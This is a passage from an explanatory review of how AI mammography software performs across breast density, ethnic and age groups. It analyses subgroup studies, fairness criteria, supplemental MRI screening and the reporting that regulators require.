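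These figures do not predict how the AI would perform in Korea. The Swedish groups use Libra cutoffs and the Korean ones use BI-RADS grades or different software, so "D" does not mean the same thing in both. The grading method affects the results, as regrading the same Korean cancers shrinks the AI's gap from 0.027 to 0.018 (third row).

The density-adjusted AUC uses each group's own mix of densities, so it doesn't remove this kind of gap. To do that, researchers have to weight both groups' stratified AUCs by the same mix. With the Swedish mix for both groups, the AI's AUC is 0.911 in each.

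A real gap may also include a difference in accuracy at the same density. If pₖ is the share of the first group's cancers in category k, and a prime marks the second group, the gap between their density-adjusted AUCs splits into two parts:

gap = Σₖ (pₖ − p′ₖ) × (AUCₖ + AUC′ₖ)/2 + Σₖ (AUCₖ − AUC′ₖ) × (pₖ + p′ₖ)/2.

The first sum is the part of the gap due to the mix of densities, and the second is the part due to unequal accuracy at the same density. If the AI's AUC were also 0.02 lower for Korean women in every density category, the total gap would be 0.047, with 0.027 from the mix and 0.020 from the lower accuracy within categories.

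The two parts can also cancel out. Suppose half of one group's cancers are in dense breasts, and the AI has an AUC of 0.93 in non-dense breasts and 0.88 in dense ones. In a second group, a fifth of the cancers are in dense breasts, and the AUCs are 0.915 and 0.865. Both groups then have an overall AUC of 0.905, although the AI is less accurate for the second group at each density.

### When to adjust for density

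Whether to adjust depends on what the comparison is for. A simple causal diagram helps, in which each arrow means "influences":

- group → breast density → accuracy
- group → other causes, such as the clinic's machines, the types of cancer or the AI's training data → accuracy

"Group" here includes everything that tends to go with membership, including body weight, reproductive history and place of residence. An unadjusted comparison includes the effects of both density and these other factors, so it measures the difference in accuracy that women in the two groups experience. A comparison at equal density removes the effect of density and shows whether anything else contributes to the difference.

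To identify which women are poorly served, a screening programme needs the gap in accuracy between groups before adjustment for density. If an AI misses more cancers in one group because women in that group have denser breasts, their cancers are still less likely to be found. Reporting only that the gap "disappears after adjustment for density" would hide this disadvantage. A developer looking for a fault in the software also needs the adjusted gap, because collecting more images from a group may not help if the problem is dense tissue.

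If an AI's performance still differs between ethnic groups after adjustment for density, the cause could be breast size rather than ethnicity itself. Two women with the same percent density can have breasts of very different sizes. If one group is heavier on average, comparing the groups within category C means comparing larger breasts with smaller ones. In *Breast area affects the performance of a commercial artificial intelligence algorithm*, a study of tomosynthesis examinations from women without cancer, Barre, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that size can affect performance in its own right.

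Age affects accuracy partly through breast density, so part of the difference between age groups comes from density. When researchers compare ethnic groups, a difference in age may only reflect who came for screening during the study, in which case adjusting for age makes the comparison fairer. Higher AI scores were associated with older age and with non-dense breasts in an analysis that included both age and density (Eugene, Parghi and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection in Breast Cancer Diagnosis*), so density probably does not account for the whole effect of age.

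Finally, studies may record cancers less completely in some groups than in others. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, point to barriers that reduce follow-up and delay diagnosis for Black women in the United States. If a missed cancer is not diagnosed until after a study ends, the study counts the woman as cancer-free. Measured sensitivity would then be too high in the group with the worst access to care.

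### The Emory tomosynthesis study

The most detailed results come from Emory University in Atlanta, where nearly half of the examinations were of Black women. Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, tested a Lunit product on 163,449 screening examinations. Lunit helped fund the study, and some of its employees were among the authors. The false positive rates below are for the product's standard threshold:

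| | Cancers | AUC (95% interval) | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 653 | 0.91 (0.89–0.92) | 71% | 7% |
| White | 619 | 0.92 (0.91–0.94) | 77% | 7% |
| Asian | 61 | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 69% | 8% |
| Hispanic | 27 | 0.87 (0.78–0.95) | 70% | 7% |
| Under 50 | 182 | 0.93 (0.91–0.95) | 71% | 5% |
| 50 to 75 | 998 | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 72% | 7% |
| Over 75 | 188 | 0.91 (0.89–0.94) | 81% | 12% |
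| Density A | 100 | 0.95 (0.92–0.97) | 73% | 5% |
| Density B | 633 | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) | 77% | 8% |
| Density C | 568 | 0.90 (0.88–0.91) | 71% | 7% |
| Density D | 51 | 0.87 (0.82–0.92) | 62% | 7% |

The final version of the study by Brown-Mulry and colleagues (2026) covers 167,860 examinations and the same number of cancers as the earlier version. They report an AUC of 0.91 overall, and an AUC of 0.88 with a sensitivity of 63% in dense breasts. The figures for dense breasts are close to the earlier ones for category D alone, so "dense" probably means extremely dense here.

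The AUCs cover only screen-detected cancers, so they probably understate the loss of accuracy in dense breasts. Of the 104 interval cancers with a recorded density, 78 were in category C or D breasts and none were in category A.

Brown-Mulry and colleagues conclude that performance was robust across demographic groups. The data support this well for the AUCs of Black and White women, which differ by 0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.02. Only 4% of the patients in the AI's training data were Black, but this does not seem to have caused a large loss in AUC for Black women.

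The sensitivity results are less reassuring, because the AI found 71% of cancers in Black women and 77% in White women at the same false positive rate. Taken alone, this 6-point difference is statistically significant (p is about 0.01), but it becomes borderline after correction for the number of groups compared. Differences in cancer type could contribute, because the AI found 83% of invasive cancers but only 55% of non-invasive ones. However, they would explain the whole gap only if the share of non-invasive cancers were about 21 percentage points higher among Black women.

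The study does not report results by race and density together, so it cannot show whether the AI was equally accurate for Black and White women at each density. Lower density among Black women could in principle hide a loss of accuracy, as in the example where the two parts cancelled out. Any hidden loss would be small here, because moving a tenth of the cancers from category D to B would raise the AUC by only 0.005.

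The AUC was 0.04 lower for Asian women than for White women, but with only 61 cancers among the Asian women, the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 0.09. Density could explain part of the difference. If the Asian women's cancers had been distributed across density categories as in the Korean study, Emory's AUCs for each category would average 0.89, compared with 0.91 for Emory's actual mix of cancers. The comparison for Hispanic women included only 27 cancers, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

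The clearest difference in the table is in false positives by age. The AI flagged 5% of healthy women under 50 and 12% of those over 75, with more than 14,000 healthy examinations in each group. Higher density cannot be the reason, because older women usually have less dense breasts. But cancer was also more common among the older women, so flagged examinations were about equally likely to show cancer in both groups (7% in women under 50 and 8% in women over 75).

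### Other evaluations of ethnic and age groups

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared Google's AI with the first human reader for 115,973 British women. For each subgroup, they tested whether the data ruled out a loss of more than 5 percentage points. Two groups failed this test on sensitivity, but a failure may reflect a group's size more than the AI's performance.

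In one group, women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 points lower. At the study's average cancer rate, these 1,132 women would have had about 20 cancers, so the difference amounts to one cancer. In the other group, women from the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, it was 7 points higher. With roughly 38 cancers, the interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher, so the result does not rule out a loss of 5 points.

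Kelly and colleagues also checked calibration, meaning whether a given score corresponds to the same chance of cancer in every group. The AI somewhat overestimated the risk for Asian women and for women aged 50 to 59, mostly at settings outside the range the study used. The mammography machine made a larger difference, with the AI recalling 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. If one ethnic group had lived near clinics with the newer model, it would have had more false alarms for a reason unrelated to density.

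Researchers often merge small groups to have enough cancers to analyse, which can hide the effect of density. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) had ethnicity data from only one of three British centres, and combined 33,505 examinations of Asian women, 19,273 of Black women and 12,282 of women of mixed or other ethnicity into a "Non-White" group. In several of the studies described earlier, Asian women had higher percent density than White women, and Black women had lower percent density before adjustment for BMI. Opposite effects of density can cancel out in such a combined group.

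That study simulated the AI as a second reader. Screening by two human readers found 9.9 cancers per 1,000 White women and 8.0 per 1,000 Non-White women, and the simulated programme found 9.6 and 7.9. These small changes are reassuring about safety but provide little evidence of the AI's own accuracy in each group, because a second human reader still read every examination on which the AI and the first reader disagreed, and a simulation of past screening cannot add cancers that nobody followed up at the time.

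Louis and colleagues measured cancer detection in clinical practice at 109 American sites, before and after they introduced AI support. The software also sent a second radiologist the suspicious examinations that the first had not recalled. Most of the authors worked for the company that makes the software.

| | Cancers found before | Cancers found with AI | Increase in detection rate (95% interval) |
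|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 449 | 289 | 20% (4–40%) |
| Hispanic | 265 | 183 | 22% (1–47%) |
| White | 699 | 484 | 22% (9–37%) |
| Other, including Asian | 289 | 210 | 23% (3–46%) |
| Non-dense breasts | 843 | 588 | 21% (9–34%) |
| Dense breasts | 859 | 578 | 23% (11–36%) |

(The later period was shorter, so it has fewer cancers despite the higher rates.)

The increases in detection are very similar, and in a model that included ethnicity, density and age, the benefit did not differ significantly between ethnic or density groups. But the interval for Black women is so wide that their true gain could be anywhere from about one-fifth to almost twice the estimate for White women. The study also lacked the follow-up needed to count missed cancers, so an equal increase in detection does not establish equal sensitivity. Asian women, the ethnic group with the densest breasts, were included in the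 "other" group, so the results cannot show how the AI performed for them.

Comparing countries raises the same difficulties. In a 2023 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), organisers tested teams' AI algorithms on 5,415 women from one American and one Australian site. Allegretto reports in *Algorithms from RSNA's AI mammography challenge perform well* that the three best algorithms together found 52% of the American cancers and 68.1% of the Australian ones. The published percentages and odds ratios are consistent with 51 of 98 American cancers and 79 of 116 Australian ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02).

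Density is only one possible cause of the gap between the sites, which may also have differed in machines, ethnic mix and types of cancer. Cancer type matters because the algorithms found 68% of invasive cancers but 43.8% of non-invasive ones. However, it could explain the whole gap only if nearly all the non-invasive cancers came from the United States. If 214 cancers were split evenly between dense and non-dense breasts, the difference in sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a 10-point loss in dense breasts could easily go unnoticed.

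### Groups defined by several traits

An AI can perform equally well for Black and White women, and for young and older women, but poorly for young Black women. Suppose its sensitivity is 60% for young Black women and older White women, and 80% for older Black women and young White women, with equal numbers of cancers in all four groups. Its sensitivity is then 70% for each race when ages are combined, and 70% for each age group when races are combined.

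Researchers can only discover this by looking at combinations of characteristics, which quickly leaves very few cancers in each group. Brown-Mulry and colleagues counted 215 combinations of race, ethnicity, density, cancer subtype and imaging findings among their 1,368 cancers, an average of about six cancers each. Missed cancers are even fewer. *External validation of a commercial artificial intelligence algorithm on a diverse population* (2025) covered almost 30,000 examinations but included only 23 cancers that radiologists had missed. The AI flagged 11 of them, 8 of which were in dense breasts. These are too few to compare by ethnicity, let alone by ethnicity and density together.

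The Emory data include too few cancers to estimate sensitivity precisely for young Black women with extremely dense breasts. Of the 1,368 cancers, 48% were in Black women, 13% in women under 50 and 4% in women with extremely dense breasts (category D). If these traits were unrelated, about three of the cancers would be in women with all three. The true number is probably higher, because young women tend to have denser breasts, but category D had only 51 cancers across all ages and races. Estimating a sensitivity of around 60% to within 10 points takes about 90 cancers. At three per study of this size, that would require more than four million examinations.

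False positives are much easier to study. By the same calculation, the Emory data would include about 970 examinations of young, healthy Black women with extremely dense breasts, enough to estimate a false positive rate of 7% to within 1.6 percentage points. A study with too few cancers to compare sensitivity in small groups can still show whether one of them has more false positives.

### Estimating accuracy from few cancers

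The most dependable solution is to collect more cancer cases from the group. Sensitivity and the AUC do not depend on how common cancer is, so researchers can gather every case in a small group from several screening programmes and add a sample of healthy women from the same group. The Swedish data set has this design. The cancers and the healthy examinations should come from the same clinics and years, or differences between machines could be mistaken for differences between women.

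Another option is a model that uses information from larger groups. For example:

log-odds of detection = a + b × (Black) + c × (under 50) + d × (category D),

where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise, and the odds are the share of cancers found divided by the share missed. The three effects can be estimated from all women with each trait, even if few women have all three. As a rough version, the Emory sensitivities of 71%, 71% and 62%, each compared with the overall 73%, combine to a prediction of 57% for young Black women with extremely dense breasts. This simple calculation may count density twice, since denser breasts could be one reason for the lower sensitivity in young women. A model fitted to the individual data would separate the two effects.

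The prediction assumes that the combination of traits has no effect of its own, which is exactly what one wants to find out. A compromise called *partial pooling* mixes the prediction with the group's own result:

estimate = w × observed + (1 − w) × predicted, with w = n/(n + m).

Here n is the number of cancers in the group, and m expresses how far the model can be trusted. An m of 20 suits groups whose true sensitivities typically differ from the predictions by about 11 percentage points. If the AI found one of three cancers in the group, the observed sensitivity of 33% would get a weight of 0.13, and the estimate would be 54%. If it found 20 of 60 cancers, the weight would be 0.75 and the estimate 39%.

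Partial pooling prevents false alarms about groups in which the AI missed one or two cancers by chance. It also makes a small group look average until the AI has missed enough of its cancers to outweigh the prediction. Researchers who use it should therefore publish the number of cancers and the unpooled result next to each pooled estimate.

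## When a gap between density categories is unfair

Whether a gap in accuracy between women with fatty breasts and women with dense breasts is unfair depends on what ought to be equal between the two groups. Researchers have proposed several criteria, and no AI can satisfy all of them if cancer is both more common and harder to see in one group.

### Five kinds of equality

- **Equal AUC:** in each density category, the AI is equally good at ranking women with cancer above healthy women.
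- **Equal sensitivity:** the AI finds the same share of the cancers in each category. *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022) uses the name "equal opportunity" for this.
- **Equal false positive rates:** healthy women are equally likely to get a false alarm in each category. Together with equal sensitivity, this makes "equalized odds".
- **Equal meaning of a score (calibration):** a given score corresponds to the same chance of cancer in each category.
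- **Equal benefit:** screening does women in each category the same amount of good.

Different cancer rates are enough to create a conflict. Among women with a positive result,

odds of cancer = odds among all women × sensitivity / false positive rate.

Equalized odds requires sensitivity and the false positive rate to be the same in both groups. If a test meets this requirement but cancer is more common in one group, a positive result means higher odds of cancer in that group than in the other.

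Differences in difficulty make the conflict worse. Take the invented AI from earlier, with an AUC of 0.921 in fatty breasts and 0.856 in dense ones, and let it read the mammograms of 10,000 women of each kind. Suppose that 50 of the women with fatty breasts and 100 of those with dense breasts have cancer, roughly the Norwegian rates for categories A and D. Suppose also that the developer has correctly converted every score into a chance of cancer. The programme can then choose between these rules (false alarms are rounded to the nearest ten):

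| Rule | Fatty: cancers found | Fatty: false alarms | Dense: cancers found | Dense: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall every woman with at least a 3% chance of cancer | 27 of 50 (54%) | 280 (2.8%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 670 (6.7%) |
| Equal false positive rates | 27 of 50 (54%) | 280 (2.8%) | 34 of 100 (34%) | 280 (2.8%) |
| Equal sensitivity | 27 of 50 (54%) | 280 (2.8%) | 54 of 100 (54%) | 790 (8.0%) |
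| Both rates equal | 17 of 50 (34%) | 280 (2.8%) | 34 of 100 (34%) | 280 (2.8%) |

The 3% rule treats women with the same chance of cancer alike, but healthy women with dense breasts get more than twice as many false alarms as those with fatty breasts. To equalize false positive rates, the programme would have to recall women with dense breasts only if their chance of cancer was at least 5.4%. It would then send home a woman with dense breasts and a 5% chance of cancer while recalling a woman with fatty breasts and a 3% chance. To equalize detection rates as well, it would have to ignore 10 of the 27 cancers that the AI found in fatty breasts. Even then, a positive result would mean a 6% chance of cancer in fatty breasts and 11% in dense ones.

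Equal benefit is harder to define. Under the 3% rule, screening finds 2.7 cancers per 1,000 women with fatty breasts and 5.0 per 1,000 with dense breasts, so women with dense breasts benefit nearly twice as much. But among women with a negative result, 2.4 per 1,000 with fatty breasts and 5.4 per 1,000 with dense breasts have a cancer that the AI missed. Binns (2017) asks whether fairness means an equal chance of some benefit or the least possible harm to those who are worst off. Here, equalising the chance of benefit would favour doing more for women with fatty breasts, while minimising harm to the worst off would favour doing more for women with dense breasts.

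Calibration alone is also a weak guarantee. An AI that gave every woman with fatty breasts a 0.5% chance of cancer and every woman with dense breasts a 1% chance would be perfectly calibrated if those were the actual rates, but it would not find any tumours.

### What the best possible AI would do

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked out which kinds of equality a model would achieve if it were as accurate as the data allow. ("Disaggregated" means reported separately by group.) They used causal diagrams to describe how groups can differ. In the diagram closest to mammography, the disease affects the image, and groups differ both in how common the disease is and in how it looks.

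In that setting, the best model that takes group membership into account is calibrated in every group, but its sensitivity and false positive rate generally differ between groups. A mammogram shows the woman's density, so an AI reading it doesn't need density as a separate input. A perfect AI should therefore behave much like the 3% rule in the table. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness even when the data represent the population well.

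They recommend adding a comparison that controls for known differences, for example by weighting two ethnic groups to the same mix of breast densities. If the gap between the groups then disappears, their different mixes of density explain it.

But Pfohl and colleagues warn that a badly fitted model can pass such a test. Suppose a developer trained an AI on too few mammograms of dense breasts, and it does poorly on them in every ethnic group. Density would explain any resulting gap between the groups, so the gap would disappear after reweighting, even though better training would have made it smaller.

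### The argument that the gap is unfair

One could argue as follows:

1. AI is less accurate for women with dense breasts.
2. The difference harms them.
3. Developers or screening programmes could avoid the difference or compensate for it.
4. A harmful difference that someone could avoid or compensate for at a reasonable cost is unfair.

So the gap is unfair.

The AI systems tested in Sweden and Canada were less accurate in denser breasts, but every new system needs its own test. Comparing only the share of cancers found can miss a loss in accuracy. In the older Norwegian data, the AI found nearly the same share of cancers in category D as in category A, but healthy women in D had more false alarms.

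Radiologists, like AI, are less accurate in dense breasts, and their accuracy may fall by more. In the Swedish data, the AI was more accurate than the radiologist at every density, so a woman with extremely dense breasts would have been better off with the AI's reading. It seems odd to say that the AI harms her because it helps women with less dense breasts even more.

This is a good argument for introducing AI but a weak one for doing nothing more, because harm also depends on what else the programme could have done for her. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive and have a relatively poor prognosis, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Most of them are found because they cause symptoms, so they can't be dismissed as harmless tumours that nobody needed to find.

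**Could anyone avoid it?** Dense tissue removes information from the image, and no amount of training can restore it. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, make this precise by splitting a model's average squared error in a group into three parts:

error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error.

Bias is how far the model's predictions consistently depart from the best possible ones, and variance is how much they would change with a different set of training examples. Even the ideal reader described earlier would have the irreducible error, so training on more mammograms of dense breasts can reduce only bias and variance.

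Chest X-rays provide a close parallel. For some diseases, a network trained only on images of women still did worse on women than on men, perhaps because breast tissue covers part of the chest. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that outlines tumours, likewise found that differences between patients explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model did.

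However, the error is irreducible only for a given kind of image. Petersen and colleagues argue that when a task is harder in one group, the remedy is often a different measurement rather than more of the same data. Such measurements exist for dense breasts. The mammogram's limits therefore excuse the AI's developer for the gap, but not the screening programme that decides which tests to offer.

An avoidable harm of this kind may not be unfair. Breast density is not a legally protected trait like age or ethnicity. Every medical test works less well on some bodies than on others, and we don't usually call that discrimination.

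One reply is that density varies with age and ethnicity, so a programme that neglects women with dense breasts neglects some protected groups more than others. This is true, but it makes the strength of the complaint depend on where a woman lives. The complaint would be strong where Asian women are a minority with unusually dense breasts, and much weaker in South Korea, where almost all women have dense breasts.

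A better reply is based on what a screening programme owes the healthy women it invites. It examines them and tells most of them that it found nothing. If it knows that this message is much less reliable for an identifiable group, and a better test is available at a reasonable cost, it owes them that test, or at least the information that their result is less reliable. This duty would be the same if density were unrelated to ethnicity or any other protected trait.

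So the argument is stronger against screening programmes than against AI. A developer is responsible for the part of the gap that better training would close, but nobody has measured how large that part is. The programme is responsible for what it does about the rest, and whether that is unfair depends on the costs and benefits of the alternatives.

### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that many methods for making AI fairer achieve equality by levelling down, which means making some or all groups worse off. In the last row of the earlier table, for example, sensitivity and false positive rates are equal across density categories, but the programme misses 10 more cancers in fatty breasts than when only false positive rates are equal, and women with dense breasts gain nothing.

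No programme would throw away results so openly, but a developer could accidentally have the same effect by training an AI with a penalty for unequal error rates. Once the AI is as accurate in dense breasts as the images allow, it can reduce the penalty further only by becoming less accurate in fatty ones. Petersen and colleagues consider this especially undesirable in medicine. Someone who values equality for its own sake could still defend it, but would have to explain what the ten women gained.

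A programme might recall fewer women with fatty breasts in order to recall more with dense breasts. Some women in the better-served group would lose, but this isn't levelling down, because other women would gain. One can reasonably argue for such a trade-off.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell prefer setting a minimum rate for every group to requiring equal rates. In the example, a programme could require a sensitivity of at least 60% in dense breasts. This would find 10 more cancers than the 3% rule, but raise false alarms from about 670 to 1,050. That is almost 40 extra false alarms for each extra cancer, because the AI has already flagged the cancers that are easiest to see. A second test that does not depend on the same image can find extra cancers with far fewer false alarms.

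### MRI and contrast mammography

The strongest evidence comes from the Dutch DENSE trial (Dense Tissue and Early Breast Neoplasm Screening) of 40,373 women with extremely dense breasts and a normal mammogram. The researchers offered some of the women an MRI scan and compared the two groups' rates of interval cancer over the next two years. *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening* reports 2.5 per 1,000 women in the group offered MRI and 5.0 per 1,000 in the other group.

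*Re-attendance in supplemental breast MRI screening rounds of the DENSE trial* (Veenhuizen, van Grinsven and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 59% of the women offered MRI had one, so the halved rate understates the scan's own effect. If the offer alone has no effect, the whole difference of 2.5 per 1,000 comes from that 59%, and the reduction among them must be about 2.5/0.59 = 4.2 per 1,000. The trial's own estimate for women who accept the scan is very similar, a fall of 4.3 per 1,000, from 5.1 to 0.8.

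The first round of MRI found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans, about four times the number of interval cancers it prevented. Roughly three quarters of these cancers would therefore not have appeared as interval cancers within two years. Later mammograms would have found some of them, perhaps at a worse stage, and others might never have caused symptoms. The second round found only 5.8 per 1,000, which suggests that the first had found tumours that had accumulated because mammography missed them.

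A full MRI scan is expensive and slow, so the British BRAID trial compared three alternatives in women aged 50 to 70 with dense breasts and a normal mammogram. These were abbreviated MRI, which takes fewer images, automated ultrasound, and contrast-enhanced mammography, which is an X-ray taken after an injection of iodine. The iodine collects in tumours because of their blood supply. The cancer figures below are from *Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques* (Gilbert, Payne and colleagues, 2025), and the recall and biopsy rates are from AuntMinnie's *BRAID study shows promise for imaging dense breasts; experts sound off*.

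| | Abbreviated MRI | Contrast mammography | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women examined | 2,130 | 2,035 | 2,141 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 (95% interval) | 17.4 (12.2–23.9) | 19.2 (13.7–26.1) | 4.2 (1.9–8.0) |
| Invasive cancers per 1,000 | 15.0 | 15.7 | 4.2 |
| Recalled | 9.7% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| Biopsy | 4.9% | 4.4% | 1.5% |

Abbreviated MRI and contrast mammography each found about four times as many cancers as ultrasound. Abbreviated MRI caused fewer than five false alarms for every cancer found, compared with almost 40 for a lower AI threshold in the invented example, but the programme has to scan 57 women to find each cancer. Contrast mammography caused 24 reactions to the iodine, one severe.

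Queen Mary University of London's *Enhanced UK breast screening could detect an extra 3500 cancers per year* estimates that adding either method to British screening could save 700 lives a year. This assumes that detecting the additional cancers prevents about one death for every five found, as it does for cancers found by mammography. This can't be checked with BRAID's results, which show how many cancers each method found. Gilbert and colleagues note that the trial doesn't estimate overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. If the additional cancers are more often harmless than those found by mammography, fewer lives would be saved than estimated.

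DENSE is better evidence for compensating with MRI because it found fewer interval cancers, but it included only women with extremely dense breasts. The case for offering MRI to everyone in category C, a much larger group with a lower cancer risk, is therefore weaker.

### What women with dense breasts are offered

In 2022, the European Society of Breast Imaging (EUSOBI) recommended offering MRI to women aged 50 to 70 with extremely dense breasts at least every four years, and preferably every two or three. *Cost-effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI and contrast-enhanced mammography* explains that the society based this advice on the DENSE trial and a cost analysis. About 8% of women in Dutch screening would qualify.

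A national programme does not have to pay for what a medical society recommends. According to *Acceptance, experience, and feedback for supplemental screening in dense breasts*, the British programme offers yearly MRI only to women with a lifetime breast cancer risk above 30%, so density alone would not qualify a woman.

Since September 2024, clinics in the United States have had to tell every woman after a mammogram whether her breasts are dense. The letter says that other tests may help and advises her to talk to her doctor, but it does not entitle her to a test. *Abbreviated MRI Protocols in Breast Cancer Diagnosis* reports that the American College of Radiology recognizes MRI, including abbreviated MRI, as an option for selected women in categories C and D.

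Telling women their breast density respects their right to know how far they can trust a normal result. But it makes up for the gap in accuracy unevenly, because what happens next depends on a woman's doctor, her insurance and her ability to follow up. It also gives about half of all women the same warning, although the trial evidence is strongest for the tenth of women in category D.

### Choosing women by AI score

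A rule based on density can miss most of the women it is meant to help. In the British cohort described earlier, category D had the highest rate of interval cancers but accounted for only 19% of them, because it contained less than 10% of the women. In New South Wales, where category D was smaller still, it accounted for 7%. Offering MRI to women in categories C and D would cover 56% of the British interval cancers, but would mean scanning more than a third of all women.

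An AI score can reflect signs of a hidden or overlooked cancer in breasts of any density. The Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial invited women with a normal mammogram and an AI score in the top 6.9%, then randomly chose which participants would have an MRI. MRI found 64 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 16.5 in the DENSE trial. The trials differed in country and participants, but a fourfold difference is too large to dismiss. If MRI scanners are scarce, choosing women by AI score rather than density finds far more cancers with the same number of scans.

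There are two reasons for caution. First, some of these cancers may have been visible on the mammogram, and a radiologist might have found them on a second look, without an MRI. Second, an AI that is less accurate in dense breasts may give a low score to a woman whose tumour is completely hidden, so she would miss the MRI that a density rule would have offered her. Selection by AI could then preserve the gap in accuracy that MRI was supposed to compensate for.

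A programme could reduce this risk by combining the two approaches, or by using an AI that predicts masking as well as cancer. The fairest test would allow the same number of scans under each rule and compare the interval cancers that remain in each density category.

Each rule also favours different groups. With a cutoff in percent density, more Asian women qualify in most Western countries, and fewer heavy women do. If radiologists grade density by eye, access also depends on who reads the mammogram. Based on the three radiologists compared earlier, a different reader could triple a woman's chance of being offered an MRI.

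Offering a scan also helps only the women who can take it up. In DENSE, two in five women offered a scan did not have it, even though it was free. To find out whether compensation reaches the women who need it, a programme should record who was offered a scan, who accepted and who went back for further rounds.

### What regulators require

American regulations already require makers of mammography software to examine subgroups. AGORA's *21 CFR § 892.2070 ("Medical image analyzer")*, an archived copy of the rule for software that marks suspicious areas, requires test data to include enough cases from important subsets to estimate accuracy in each, with confidence intervals. The product's labelling must summarize results by relevant factors, "such as lesion and organ characteristics". Breast density is such a characteristic, but the rule does not name it or specify how many cancers are enough.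 A related rule in the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, has the same requirement on subsets.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance goes further. It recommends that labelling give confidence intervals for all performance estimates and explain how the device performs in important subgroups, such as those defined by age, ethnicity, clinic and equipment. If a device has several operating points, the labelling should give subgroup results for each. Reporting these results by density would show whether an AI has equal sensitivity across density categories only because it raises more false alarms in dense breasts. However, the guidance does not list density among its examples, and it is not binding. It was still a draft in October 2026, though the agency had made finishing it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots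 next year*).

In April 2026, the FDA also rejected a petition to exempt some radiology software from the usual review before sale (Carey, 2026, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). The petitioner argued that radiologists would readily notice if a product got worse. The agency replied that in screening mammography, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. This reasoning applies even more strongly to missed cancers in dense breasts, which may not be discovered for a year or two.

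Written rules have not yet led to many thorough assessments. The FDA has authorized more than 1,000 AI devices, but Ruffle and colleagues say the devices are rarely formally checked to see whether they work equally well for different patients.

Scientific journals have their own standards. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for prediction models, calls for performance estimates with confidence intervals for key subgroups. Like the FDA's draft, it lets researchers decide which subgroups matter.

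### What a fair report should contain

For breast density, a study or product label would need at least the following:

- The method used to measure density, the cutoffs and the share of women in each category. The share of women in category D varied more than tenfold between the studies described earlier.
- The number of screen-detected and interval cancers in each category. Without them, readers cannot tell whether "no significant difference" reflects equal accuracy or a handful of cancers.
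- The length of follow-up, and whether the researchers used a cancer registry to find cancers diagnosed elsewhere. It should cover at least the time until the next screen.
- Sensitivity and specificity in each category at the threshold that programmes will actually use. An AUC alone doesn't show whether women with dense breasts will have more missed cancers, more false alarms or both.
- Confidence intervals for every category and for the differences between categories.
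- The results of radiologists reading the same women's mammograms, compared at the same false positive rate within each category. This separates a weakness of the AI from a weakness of mammography, and so helps to show whether the developer or the programme has to act.
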